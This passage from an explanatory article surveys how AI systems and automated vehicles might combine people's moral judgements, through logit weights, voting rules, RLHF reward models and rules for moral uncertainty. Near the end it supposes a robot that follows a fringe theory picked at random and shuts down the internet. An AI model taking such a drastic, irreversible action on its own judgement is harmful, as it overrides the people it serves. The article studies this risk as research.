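The group was narrow, since 78% were students, 80% were aged 18 to 24, and only 8% travelled mainly by car. People who mostly walk, cycle or take the train may judge a speeding car differently from people who drive to work. *Modelling societal preferences* presents the weights as a proof of concept and recommends repeating the experiment in other countries. *Ethics of automated vehicles* proposes that governmental bodies define the functions with input from citizens, and that the functions differ between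 regions. A government that did this would need to sample the people who use its roads.

Only 19% of participants said that the six attributes completely defined how a car should decide, while 33% said they did not and 48% were unsure. Many of the additions participants suggested, such as damage to the car, were things the researchers had left out for simplicity. Some people wanted to know about the weather or how certain the outcomes were. The researchers reply that the car would take these into account when it predicted the outcomes. But every outcome in the questions was certain, so the answers don't directly show how people weigh a small chance of death against a certain injury.

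All of these experiments come from the group that designed the function. The outside studies described below use similar methods on different problems and have some of the same difficulties, but they do not repeat the group's experiments.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

In a kidney exchange, patients with a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. A computer looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney. Often several sets tie, so the exchange needs a way to choose among them.

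Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used the public's choices to break ties. They first asked 100 people which attributes of a patient should count and which should not. The most popular choices for what should count were age, behaviour that affects health, and general health, though age had an advantage because the researchers had mentioned it as an example. They then described eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and were either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. A second group of 289 people chose between every possible pair of these patients, which gave 8,092 comparisons.

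The researchers analysed the answers with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each patient a positive score, *p*, and predicts that patient *i* will be chosen over patient *j* with probability *p_i* / (*p_i* + *p_j*). This is the logit model in another form, with V equal to the logarithm of *p*. The young, healthy patient who rarely drank got a score of 1. An otherwise identical patient with cancer in remission got 0.236, and the old patient with cancer who drank heavily got 0.003.

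Simply adding up these scores would favor a transplant for one patient of the first kind over transplants for four of the second, whose scores total only 0.944. Freedman and colleagues point out that a score four times as high means people nearly always prefer that patient, not that saving them is four times as important. They had also never asked anyone to choose between different numbers of patients. Their algorithm therefore finds the largest possible number of transplants first, and uses the scores only to choose between solutions of that size.

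In simulations of five years of exchanges, about 62% of patients got a kidney with or without the scores. When the scores were used, the most favoured patients were matched nearly twice as often as the least favoured. The scores mainly affected patients who were hard to match because of their own blood type or their donor's. Other patients had a good chance of a match either way.

The researchers then replaced the scores with almost equal numbers in the same order, running from 1 down to 0.993. The results barely changed. Knowing which patients people preferred was enough to break ties, and the size of the preference hardly mattered.

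The example of the two cats showed that order alone is not enough for a car, but the kidney study suggests a more modest use for estimated weights. Engineers could program a car to discard every manoeuvre that is clearly more dangerous than another, then use the public's weights to choose among the rest. The first stage of the Utrecht function is an attempt at this, but its high-harm group is so broad that the weights still decide between a death and an injury.

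### Changing answers

Most surveys ask each question once, on the assumption that people would give the same answer a week later. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with their positions and the order of their attributes shuffled to make them harder to recognise.

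People almost always repeated their own answer on pairs that nearly everyone agreed about, but on controversial pairs they departed from their usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time. In the larger of two experiments, only 5 of the 52 participants whose answers were analysed were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

Haste does not seem to explain the changes, since people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. Their answers were least stable when their own estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores. This makes the weights harder to estimate, because these close choices are the most informative about how someone trades one attribute against another. A choice between an obviously better and an obviously worse option reveals little about those trade-offs.

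Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of the pairs on average, compared with 73% for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement comes from fitting a model to only 60 answers. To measure this, the researchers simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly, and the models of each simulated participant agreed on 89% of the pairs. The remaining gap of about nine percentage points suggests that real people changed how they decided from one session to the next.

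If these changes are random, a logit model can handle them, because it already treats choices as partly random, and collecting more answers will average out the noise. It does less well if people's priorities shift with their mood or the day's news, since everyone who answers on the same day may shift together. Noise can also matter when the average is close to an even split. In one controversial pair, participants chose an underweight patient with an elderly dependent over an obese patient who would gain ten more years of life 52.9% of the time. They also departed from their own usual answers about 14% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues conclude that such a narrow majority is hard to rely on.

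Their participants were Americans recruited online, with no stake in the outcome, so doctors or patients might answer more consistently. The Utrecht study cannot show whether people choose consistently about cars, because its questions were all different. Gros and colleagues report, as a sign of consistency, that participants switched between the first and second option on 56% of consecutive questions, but somebody tossing a coin would also switch about half the time. Some participants said they might answer differently if they saw the same scenario again.

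### What the weights cannot express

Even a perfectly consistent person may not decide by adding up weights. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney and why. Some participants assigned points to each patient, much as a logit model does. Others ignored most of the attributes to simplify the decision. Half of them used thresholds or other non-linear rules. For example, someone might care whether a patient will live another five years, but not whether the patient will live another twenty or twenty-five.

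Four of the 20 participants changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements, some because they wanted more information about the patients. An interview is an unusual setting, and people may invent tidy reasons for intuitive decisions. But changing one's mind after reflection is different from the random variation that a logit model assumes. The later answer may be better, and a model that averages the two discards what the person has learned.

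The Utrecht function can represent a threshold, because each level of an attribute has its own weight, but it can't represent an attribute whose importance depends on another attribute. Several participants in the Utrecht study said that responsibility mattered less to them if the person harmed was a child. In the critical model, responsibility matters as much for children as for adults. Suppose a car must kill either a child who ran into the road or a blameless adult aged 20 to 49, with everything else equal. The child's age and responsibility contribute −1.30 and the adult's contribute −3.66, so the function favors killing the child, and the model predicts that 91% of people would agree.

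It is hard to believe that 91% really would. A researcher could add a separate weight for children who are fully responsible, which might well reverse the result. But six attributes with four levels each have 240 possible pairs of levels from different attributes, and the answers to 30 questions aren't enough to work out which pairs need their own weights. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need different ways of eliciting and modelling moral judgements, not just more data for the same linear models. Most of their interviewees thought AI could help allocate kidneys, but 17 of the 20 wanted caution and substantial human oversight.

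### Text and video

People's choices also depend on how researchers present the options. In her doctoral thesis, *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles*, Gros (2026) compared text, images and 3D video, and found that immersive formats made people reason more about outcomes. A text survey may therefore give rules and responsibility more influence than the same survey in video would.

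Gros and colleagues used text for the choice experiment because it can present six attributes clearly at once. A video can show that a pedestrian is old, but it can't easily show that a manoeuvre is a moderate infraction or that it will leave someone with lasting trauma. Some participants disliked having only text, and one said, "I'd be more confident if I could see the situation".

Neither format is obviously correct. Video is closer to what a witness to a crash would see, but it also shows faces, clothes and other details that a society may not want to affect how its cars behave. Text removes these details along with some of the horror. Researchers could run the same experiment in both formats and look for choices that stay the same. Where the choices differ, someone has to decide which set should count, on grounds other than the data.

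### When small differences matter

Errors in the weights are harmless if they don't change what the car does. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) examined how often that is so by simulating a car behind a slow cyclist on a road where double solid lines forbid overtaking. The car could stay behind or pass with a small, medium or large gap. A policymaker wanted it to keep to its lane, a driver wanted to save time, and the cyclist wanted space and no car lingering behind. The researchers wrote a formula for each person's view and set the weights by hand, so their study does not test the Utrecht method.

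With equal weights, the car passed the bicycle with the smallest gap, and staying behind ranked last. Giving more weight to the cyclist made the car leave a large gap, and giving more to the policymaker kept it behind the bicycle. Near the boundaries between these choices, a slight change in the weights abruptly changed the car's behavior. The formula included a factor to discourage anyone from neglecting one of the three people. But that factor multiplies every trajectory's score by the same amount, so it cannot change which one ranks first unless it reduces all the scores to zero.

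Large changes in the weights had almost no effect in the kidney study because Freedman and colleagues changed the weights without changing the order of the patients. But on the road, each option is better in one respect and worse in another, so changing the weights can change the order of the options.

The Utrecht weights contain similar boundaries. Suppose a car in a non-critical scenario can run a red light without hurting anyone, or obey the light and cause a small fracture, with everything else equal. Running the light scores 1.09 − 0.99 = 0.10, and obeying it scores −0.03 + 0.02 = −0.01. The difference is 0.11, but the standard error of the weight for a severe violation is 0.27, so a different sample of 87 students could easily have produced weights that reverse the choice.

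Even in a close call, which side of the boundary the estimate falls on matters a good deal to the person with the broken arm, and every car with the same function will make the same choice. Close calls could reasonably be treated as unimportant if approval were the only aim, because the model predicts that 53% of people would approve of running the light and 47% would not, so either choice would displease about as many people.

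## How can people who disagree be combined into one objective?

When people disagree about what a vehicle should do, somebody has to choose a rule for combining their judgements. Reasonable rules can lead to different actions even when the judgements are the same.

Suppose a town is deciding how its self-driving buses should treat cyclists ahead of them. A bus can overtake quickly with a small gap (X), overtake slowly with a wider gap (Y), or wait behind (Z). Sixty percent of residents mostly drive and forty percent mostly cycle. Each resident scores the options from 0 to 10, and residents in the same group give the same scores.

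| | Drivers' score | Cyclists' score | Weighted sum | Borda points per resident | Worse-off group's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Y | 6 | 5 | 5.6 | 1.0 | 5 |
| Z | 4 | 10 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 4 |

X wins a majority vote with 60%. X also wins the Borda count, in which each resident gives two points to their favourite option, one to the next and none to the last. The weighted sum in equation 2 selects Z, because cyclists gain more from Z than drivers lose. The maximin rule, which maximises the welfare of the worst-off group, selects Y.

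### Comparing one person's scores with another's

Majority vote and the Borda count use only the order in which each resident ranks the options. A cyclist who finds X slightly annoying therefore has the same influence as one who is terrified of it. But nobody has to decide whether a driver's 6 means the same as a cyclist's 6.

The weighted sum requires part of that comparison, because it assumes that gaining a point is worth the same to everybody. If the cyclists felt just as strongly but used only the lower half of the scale, scoring the options 0, 2.5 and 5, the totals would be 6.0, 4.6 and 4.4, and X would win. But adding 10 to all the cyclists' original scores would not change the ranking, because every option's total would rise by 4.

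Maximin, by contrast, requires people's levels to be comparable, because it has to identify who is worst off. If we added 10 to the cyclists' scores, they would not be worse off than the drivers under any option, so maximin would depend only on the drivers' scores and select X.

Giving everyone the same scale from 0 to 10 doesn't settle how to compare people, as Ben's steep curve in the concert example showed. But refusing all comparisons is hard to defend. Almost everyone would agree that losing a leg is worse for one person than a minute's delay is for another, and a rule that uses only rankings can't take this into account.

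### Arrow's theorem

Rules based on rankings have another limit, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, explain its relevance to AI. Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a ranking for society, and asked for four things:

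- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- Society's ranking is complete and contains no cycles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, society ranks A above B.
- Society's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two, and not on their opinions of other options. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Only a dictatorship, in which society always adopts one particular person's strict preferences, satisfies all four conditions. Designers who want to avoid a dictatorship usually give up the last condition, but different ways of doing so lead to different results. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters.

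| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majorities form a cycle. C wins the Borda count. A wins an instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes. B wins under ranked pairs, which here breaks the cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority.

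Without the independence condition, trivial changes to the options can also affect the result. Suppose engineers split Z into three versions, in which the bus waits 10, 11 or 12 metres behind the cyclist, and everyone slightly prefers the shorter distances. With five options, a favourite gets four Borda points. X now averages 2.4 points and the best version of Z averages 2.8, so Z wins, although nobody has changed their mind about cyclists. Voting theorists call such near-duplicates clones. They are common among a language model's possible answers because it can phrase one answer in many ways.

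Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out the weighted sum, because the sum uses scores and not just rankings. But a weighted sum is meaningful only if one person's points are comparable with another's. Unless opinions follow a convenient pattern, a designer must either make such comparisons or give up one of Arrow's conditions.

### From the Moral Machine to a voting system

The Moral Machine, the online experiment mentioned at the start, is the best-known source of data for a rule of this kind. Each session presented 13 dilemmas in which a self-driving car could not avoid killing someone, and the visitor chose between two illustrated outcomes. The characters differed in features such as number, age, sex, fitness, social status, species and whether they were crossing legally.

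Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues grouped countries with similar answers into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in the Southern one. A worldwide average would therefore misrepresent whole regions. Even a national average might misrepresent a country, because the visitors were volunteers who found the website, not a random sample.

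As *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out, three of the experiment's authors also helped to propose a voting system based on it. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people. Their system has four steps:

1. People compare pairs of outcomes.
2. A program estimates weights for each person, using a close relative of the logit model.
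3. The program averages everyone's weights to get one summary model.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, it uses the summary model to predict how voters would rank the available outcomes, and applies a voting rule to those rankings.

The car would hold this vote only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle it.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of voting rule in the last step hardly matters. The outcome with the highest average score wins or ties for first under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never makes an option do worse because a voter ranks it higher. Majority-style voting and the Borda count both meet these conditions. The proof works because the summary model describes the population as one average person whose answers vary at random. If X has a higher average score than Y, any ranking with X above Y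 is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped.

The town with the buses does not fit this description, because 40 percent of its residents rank the options Z, Y, X and nobody ranks them Z, X, Y, even though X beats Y overall. The voting rules can therefore disagree. For example, a rule that picks the option with the fewest last places meets the theorem's conditions but would choose Y, which nobody ranks last. Noothigattu and colleagues' voting rules agree because averaging the weights has already removed this kind of disagreement, so the important choice is made in the third step.

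### What averaging does to minorities

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined averaging by imagining a majority and a minority, each with members who share the same preferences. They measured how often the minority gets its way when the two groups disagree. Each group's weights form an arrow that points towards the outcomes it prefers, and the groups disagree more often when the angle between their arrows is wider. Averaging the weights produces a third arrow between the other two.

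The minority's share of victories is smaller than its share of the population, even if everyone is honest. For a minority of 40%, the geometry gives these results:

| How often the groups disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 1/2 of all cases | 37% |
| 5/6 of all cases | 26% |
| 17/18 of all cases | 11% |

If the two groups want nearly opposite things, most of their weights cancel out and the remainder favors the majority, so the minority loses most when it disagrees most. Averaging is still better for the minority than a separate majority vote on each dilemma, because the minority would lose every vote.

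Dishonest reporting makes the problem worse. Feffer and colleagues show that whatever weights the minority reports, the majority can report weights that make the average match its own true preferences. A stable outcome, in which neither group could gain by changing its report, may not exist, but in any that does, the majority wins every dispute. This result assumes that each group acts together and reports its weights directly. A million anonymous visitors to a website could hardly coordinate their answers, but a motoring organisation might do so by telling its members how to respond.

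Two alternatives are harder to manipulate. One is a random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows their weights. Nobody gains by lying, and a 40% minority wins 40% of disputes on average, but the person picked may have cruel or careless views. The other is to take the median. Conitzer and colleagues describe three people whose honest ratings of an answer are 3, 6 and 6. If the first person reports 0 instead, the mean falls from 5 to 4, closer to their real opinion, but the median stays at 6. In the town, however, the median would give the cyclists no influence, because the residents' median scores of 10, 6 and 4 are exactly the drivers' scores.

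### Hidden differences among raters

Developers of language models often combine people's judgements without explicitly choosing a rule for doing so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers pool the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how good each answer is. They then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted scores.

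*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a standard reward model ranks answers by Borda count when it lacks information that affected the comparisons, such as who made them. The paper calls this information hidden context. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of answers is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

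A standard reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula from the kidney study, which turns the difference between two answers' scores into a predicted probability that one beats the other. Training raises an answer's score if it wins more often than predicted and lowers it if it wins less often, until each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. Answers with higher actual win rates therefore get higher scores, and ranking answers by average win rate is equivalent to ranking them by Borda count.

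In the bus example, X wins 60% of its comparisons, Y wins 50% and Z wins 40%. The fitted scores are about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. They don't show that the cyclists dread X, or that there are two groups. A town of nearly indifferent people who answer inconsistently could produce the same scores.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Suppose information about grants for poorer students annoys 80% of users by one point and benefits the other 20% by 20 points. Including it adds an average of 3.2 points per user, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score responses higher without it. No method can reliably correct this from pairwise choices alone, because the same choices can come from preferences of different strengths. However, the Borda count also limits the influence of people with extreme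 preferences, which is an advantage if those preferences are dangerous.

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels showing which was which. They checked how often it preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick chatbots into misbehaving. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. One of the new models did so 13.4% of the time when the researchers ranked answers by the bottom of their predicted ranges. With this ranking, its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

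When ranked by average score, however, the new model's answers were harmful 32.1% of the time, worse than the standard result. The improvement therefore came from the cautious rule for using the ranges. That rule resembles maximin because it gives a low score to any answer that some raters would strongly reject.

### Keeping objectives separate

Another approach is to keep the conflicting objectives separate until the machine has to choose. Peter Vamplew and colleagues argued for this in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (2018). One of their arguments is that a weighted sum can't select some reasonable compromises, whatever the weights.

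Option Y is an example. If *w* is the weight on the drivers' scores and 1 − *w* the weight on the cyclists', the totals are:

- X: 10*w*
- Y: 5 + *w*
- Z: 10 − 6*w*

Y beats X only if *w* is below 5/9, and beats Z only if *w* is above 5/7. No weight meets both conditions, so a weighted sum never selects Y, although no other single option is better for both groups. A defender of weighted sums could reply that the buses should alternate. If they followed Z 60% of the time and X 40% of the time, drivers would average 6.4 and cyclists 6.0, which is better for both groups than Y. This is a good reply for delays, which even out over many trips. It is a poor reply for injuries, because a cyclist hit by a bus on a day when it follows X is not made whole by the other days.

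Vamplew and colleagues favour methods that can choose options like Y. One method sets a threshold that a particular objective must reach before anything else counts. If the town required a score of at least 5 for each group, only Y would qualify. With a threshold of 4, Z would qualify too, and would win if the town then used the weighted sum. The result depends heavily on the threshold, which may be hard to justify.

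### Soft maximin

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, replace the threshold with a curve. Their most successful version transforms the score *x* on each objective and adds up the results:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) if x is 0 or below

The logarithm makes each further gain count for less, while the exponential makes each further loss count for more. A very bad score on one objective can therefore outweigh large gains on others, but a small loss can't override every gain the way it could under strict maximin.

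Suppose a delivery robot has three plans, which it scores for speed and safety.

| Plan | Speed | Safety | Plain sum | Lowest score | Soft maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.79 |
| Brisk | 100 | −1 | 99 | −1 | 2.90 |
| Reckless | 100 | −3 | 97 | −3 | −14.47 |

Soft maximin and the plain sum both rank the brisk plan first. The plain sum ranks the reckless plan a close second, while soft maximin ranks it far below the careful plan. Strict maximin would rank the careful plan first, giving up a lot of speed for a small gain in safety.

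The result depends on which outcome is scored as zero. Smith and colleagues score doing nothing as zero. If the town's original scores already do this, Z wins under soft maximin weighted by group size. But if doing nothing scored 5, the town must subtract 5 from every score. The cyclists' score for X becomes −5, which the exponential turns into about −147, and the drivers' score for Z becomes −1. Y then wins. So the town would have to agree on what "doing nothing" means for a bus that is already moving.

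Smith and colleagues tested their formulas in four small simulated worlds, where a program learned by trial and error. In one, it carried bottles along a corridor and lost points for dropping them. In others, it had to avoid pushing a box against a wall or leaving doors open. The program received one reward for completing the task and another for avoiding damage. The researchers also multiplied each reward by factors from 0.01 to 100 to test the effect of a badly chosen scale. The table compares average scores during learning for soft maximin and the best earlier threshold method, with higher scores being better.

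| World | Original scale: soft / threshold | Task reward × 100: soft / threshold | Damage penalty × 100: soft / threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 5.57 / 2.55 | 5.38 / 2.04 | −4.33 / −0.21 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.44 / 26.40 | 27.11 / 27.41 | 16.39 / 17.02 |
| Box | 11.06 / 10.91 | 10.86 / 9.90 | 2.97 / 10.67 |
| Doors | 4.31 / 4.51 | 4.94 / 4.01 | 2.98 / 2.06 |

Soft maximin did clearly better in the breakable bottles test, unless the damage penalty was badly scaled. It still performed well when the task reward was exaggerated, but it did much worse in most of the test worlds when the damage penalty was exaggerated. After training, the two methods performed almost equally well, so soft maximin's main benefit was making fewer mistakes while learning. The tests involved only two objectives and no disagreements between people, so they are weak evidence that the formula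 would combine a society's views well.

With dozens of objectives, almost any action will be bad for at least one of them, so the machine may end up doing nothing. Smith and colleagues suggest that it ask a person for help when soft maximin rules out the action a plain sum would choose and leaves no usable alternative.

### Choosing the rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should explicitly choose a rule for combining feedback, instead of using whichever one their training method implies. In one proposal, a jury ranks several answers to each question, a voting rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. In another, a model predicts how people with different characteristics would rate an answer, and developers combine the predictions for a representative sample of the public. The second proposal could correct for a shortage of poorer students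 among the raters, but only if the model predicts their views accurately, without relying on stereotypes.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what researchers have since learned about such rules. It reports that real reward models can rank an answer below one that everyone likes less, which a Borda count never does. This can happen when a model scores answers by a limited set of features. For example, if most comparisons favour short answers, the model may learn to penalise length so strongly that it ranks a long answer below a shorter one, even though every rater preferred the long one. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) shows that rules that adjust the weight of ethical theories to the situation can also override unanimous preferences.

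Researchers have partly solved the problem of clones by giving each answer less weight when many others are similar to it, so that three versions of Z would count for about as much as one. Somebody still has to decide how to measure similarity, and a program may rate two answers as almost identical when they differ by a single "not".

Other researchers avoid giving each answer a single score. In Nash learning from human feedback, developers train a language model to produce answers that people would prefer, on average, to those of any rival model. If the majorities form a cycle, the ideal model chooses among the answers by lottery. For Conitzer and colleagues' 23 voters, the lottery would choose A 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%, and no other option or lottery would beat it on average.

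Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, this method has the best possible worst-case guarantee of any rule based on anonymous pairwise choices. The guarantee limits how far people's average satisfaction can fall below the highest achievable level. It gets weaker as people answer more consistently, because someone who always picks the option they prefer gives no clue about how much they prefer it, while someone who occasionally picks the other one reveals that the choice was close. X beats both other options by majority vote, so the method would choose X every time, and the guarantee does little for the town's cyclists.

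Asking people for slightly more information may help more than a more sophisticated rule for combining their answers. If each person makes only one comparison, a 50–50 split could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two camps strongly disagree. If each person makes two, researchers can check whether the answers are correlated, as they would be with two camps. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under some assumptions about how people choose, two comparisons per person are enough to work out which types of people make up the population. Developers could then apply maximin or any other rule. This would be a small change to most surveys, though real answers may not fit the assumptions.

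Developers can also train several reward models. In 2025, Halpern and three colleagues proposed a small set whose combined choices reproduce the disagreement in the data. A chatbot could use such a set to list several common views, or to follow the one closest to the user's own. This handles disagreement better than a bland average when an answer affects only the person who reads it. But a bus has to pass a cyclist at one particular distance, and choosing that distance to match the passengers' views would leave out the cyclist's.

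## How can ethical theories that disagree be weighed against each other?

Even a designer who doesn't have to represent the public could be unsure which ethical theory is correct. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty and distinguish it from uncertainty about facts. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Even if she knows exactly what the nets would do, she may not know how much she owes to distant strangers.

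A designer can give each theory a credence, a degree of belief from 0 to 1, instead of choosing one theory. The credences add up to 1. Each option also has a choiceworthiness under each theory, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing it according to that theory. A rule then turns the credences and choiceworthiness into a decision. Eckersley's probability distribution over rankings, described earlier, is an uncertain objective of this kind.

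### A lie before surgery

Suppose a patient about to have surgery asks a hospital robot whether her brother survived the crash they were both in. He did not, and the shock of finding out could make the operation riskier. The robot's designer has a credence of 0.6 in a utilitarian theory that scores a comforting lie at +10, and 0.4 in a deontological theory that scores it at −100. Both theories score honesty at 0. The table shows the choice under each of three decision rules.

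| Rule | Lie | Truth | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the likeliest theory | 10 | 0 | lie |
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | −34 | 0 | truth |
| Normalise by variance, then maximise | 0.2 | −0.2 | lie |

The first rule, My Favourite Theory, is easy to apply, but the result depends on how the designer counts theories. If the designer splits the utilitarian theory into two versions and gives each a credence of 0.3, the deontological theory becomes the favourite and the robot tells the truth. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give a more extreme case. Someone who is 90% sure of utilitarianism, but divides that credence equally among ten variants, would have to follow egoism if they gave it the remaining 10%.

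A related rule, My Favourite Option, avoids this by selecting the option most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord compare the rules using Kira, who is ordering dinner. She has 40% credence in a theory that permits only the pork pie, 30% in one that permits only linguine with clams, 10% in one that permits only lentil curry, and 20% in one that forbids pork and permits the other two. My Favourite Theory selects the pie. My Favourite Option selects the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible.

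Both rules ignore how much is at stake. If Kira's favourite theory is right, she loses only a little pleasure by choosing the curry, but if one of the others is right, choosing the pie is a serious wrong. Expected choiceworthiness accounts for this by multiplying each theory's score for an option by its credence and adding the results. For the robot's lie, that gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34. For Kira, it would probably recommend the curry. *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2020) argues that a decision should depend on both the probability of each theory and how much the options differ according to it. *Moral Uncertainty* defends a form of this rule as the default.

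### Comparing the scales

The −34 depends on a comparison that nobody has justified. As with the car's scores, dividing all of a theory's scores by ten changes none of its preferences, so the lie could just as well score −10 under the deontological theory. The total would then be 6 − 4 = +2, and the robot would lie. The choice changes at a score of −15, and no deontologist has a way to measure whether a lie scores above or below that.

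Some theories share a scale. Two utilitarians who disagree only about whether clams can suffer can measure a person's pleasure in the same units, but a utilitarian and a deontologist have no common unit. MacAskill and colleagues therefore recommend different methods for different kinds of theory. They would maximise expected choiceworthiness where scores are comparable across theories, normalise by variance where each theory has its own scale, and use the Borda count where a theory only ranks options.

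A second difficulty, fanaticism, would remain even if every theory used the same scale. Newberry and Ord describe a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. Someone who thought this theory almost certainly false might still have to plan their whole life around it, because there are so many insects. In the hospital example, a credence of 0.001 in a theory that scored the lie at −1,000,000 would contribute −1,000 to the total and decide the matter. If a theory scored the lie at minus infinity, as an absolute prohibition might, any credence above zero would be enough to decide it.

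Defenders of expected choiceworthiness can reply that people rightly take small risks of disaster seriously, as engineers do when they design dams for floods that will probably never come. This is a good reply when the stakes are real. But a hydrologist can estimate the damage from a flood, whereas the −1,000,000 may just be an artefact of how someone wrote the theory down. Expected choiceworthiness would also let anyone control the robot by getting one sufficiently extreme theory onto its list.

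### Normalising by variance

Variance normalisation gives each theory the same spread of scores. For each theory, the designer subtracts the average score from every score and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from the average. The utilitarian scores of 10 and 0 have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, so they become +1 and −1. The deontological scores of −100 and 0 become −1 and +1. The lie's total is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the robot lies.

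This removes the arbitrary scale and prevents fanaticism, but it also removes real differences in stakes. With two options, every theory that prefers one gives it +1 and the other −1, so the option backed by more credence is always chosen. The robot would lie even if the utilitarian benefit were trivial and the deontological wrong enormous.

With more options, the method can find a compromise. Suppose the robot can also tell the patient that a doctor will answer her question. This option scores 8 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one because it is slightly evasive.

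| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Expected choiceworthiness | Total after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 10 | −100 | −34 | −0.01 |
| Refer her to a doctor | 8 | −10 | 0.8 | 0.51 |
| Tell the truth | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.51 |

Both methods now select the referral. My Favourite Theory still selects the lie.

### A moral parliament

Newberry and Ord propose a rule that needs no common scale. They imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates negotiate and then use proportional chances voting, in which each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. This gives a minority something to bargain with, because even a few votes have some chance of winning.

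In the hospital example, 60 delegates are utilitarian and 40 are deontological. Without a deal, the robot has a 60% chance of lying and a 40% chance of telling the truth. That lottery has an expected score of 6 under the utilitarian theory and −60 under the deontological one. Referring the patient to a doctor scores 8 and −10, so both groups do better by agreeing to vote for it, and neither has to compare its theory's scores with the other's.

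But the deal has to be binding. Even after everyone has agreed to the referral, a utilitarian delegate could secretly vote for the lie and raise the lie's chance of winning by one percentage point, a small gain by the delegate's own theory. Delegates can also trade votes across decisions. Those who represent Kira's human-centred theory lose little if she skips the pie, so they might agree to that in exchange for support on something that matters more to them.

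The parliament still has to vote on a list of options, which Newberry and Ord would largely leave to common sense. A person can choose the options this way, but a robot's designer would have to write the common sense down. In an early description of the parliament, Bostrom (2009) called it a kind of metaphor that was not exactly correct and somewhat under-determined. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, later studied it using bargaining theory, the branch of game theory about how parties reach agreements.

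Choosing at random is also dangerous for a machine. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a theory opposed to all technology, with a credence of 0.1%, that favours shutting down the internet forever. If a robot able to do so picked a theory at random, weighted by credence, before every decision, it would have a 63% chance of shutting down the internet within 1,000 decisions. Picking only once, before deployment, would help, but different teams would make separate picks for their own machines, and every change in the credences would require a new one. In Newberry and Ord's parliament, the other delegates could try to offer concessions to the one who wants the shutdown, though that delegate would have little reason to settle for small ones.

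### Trolley experiments

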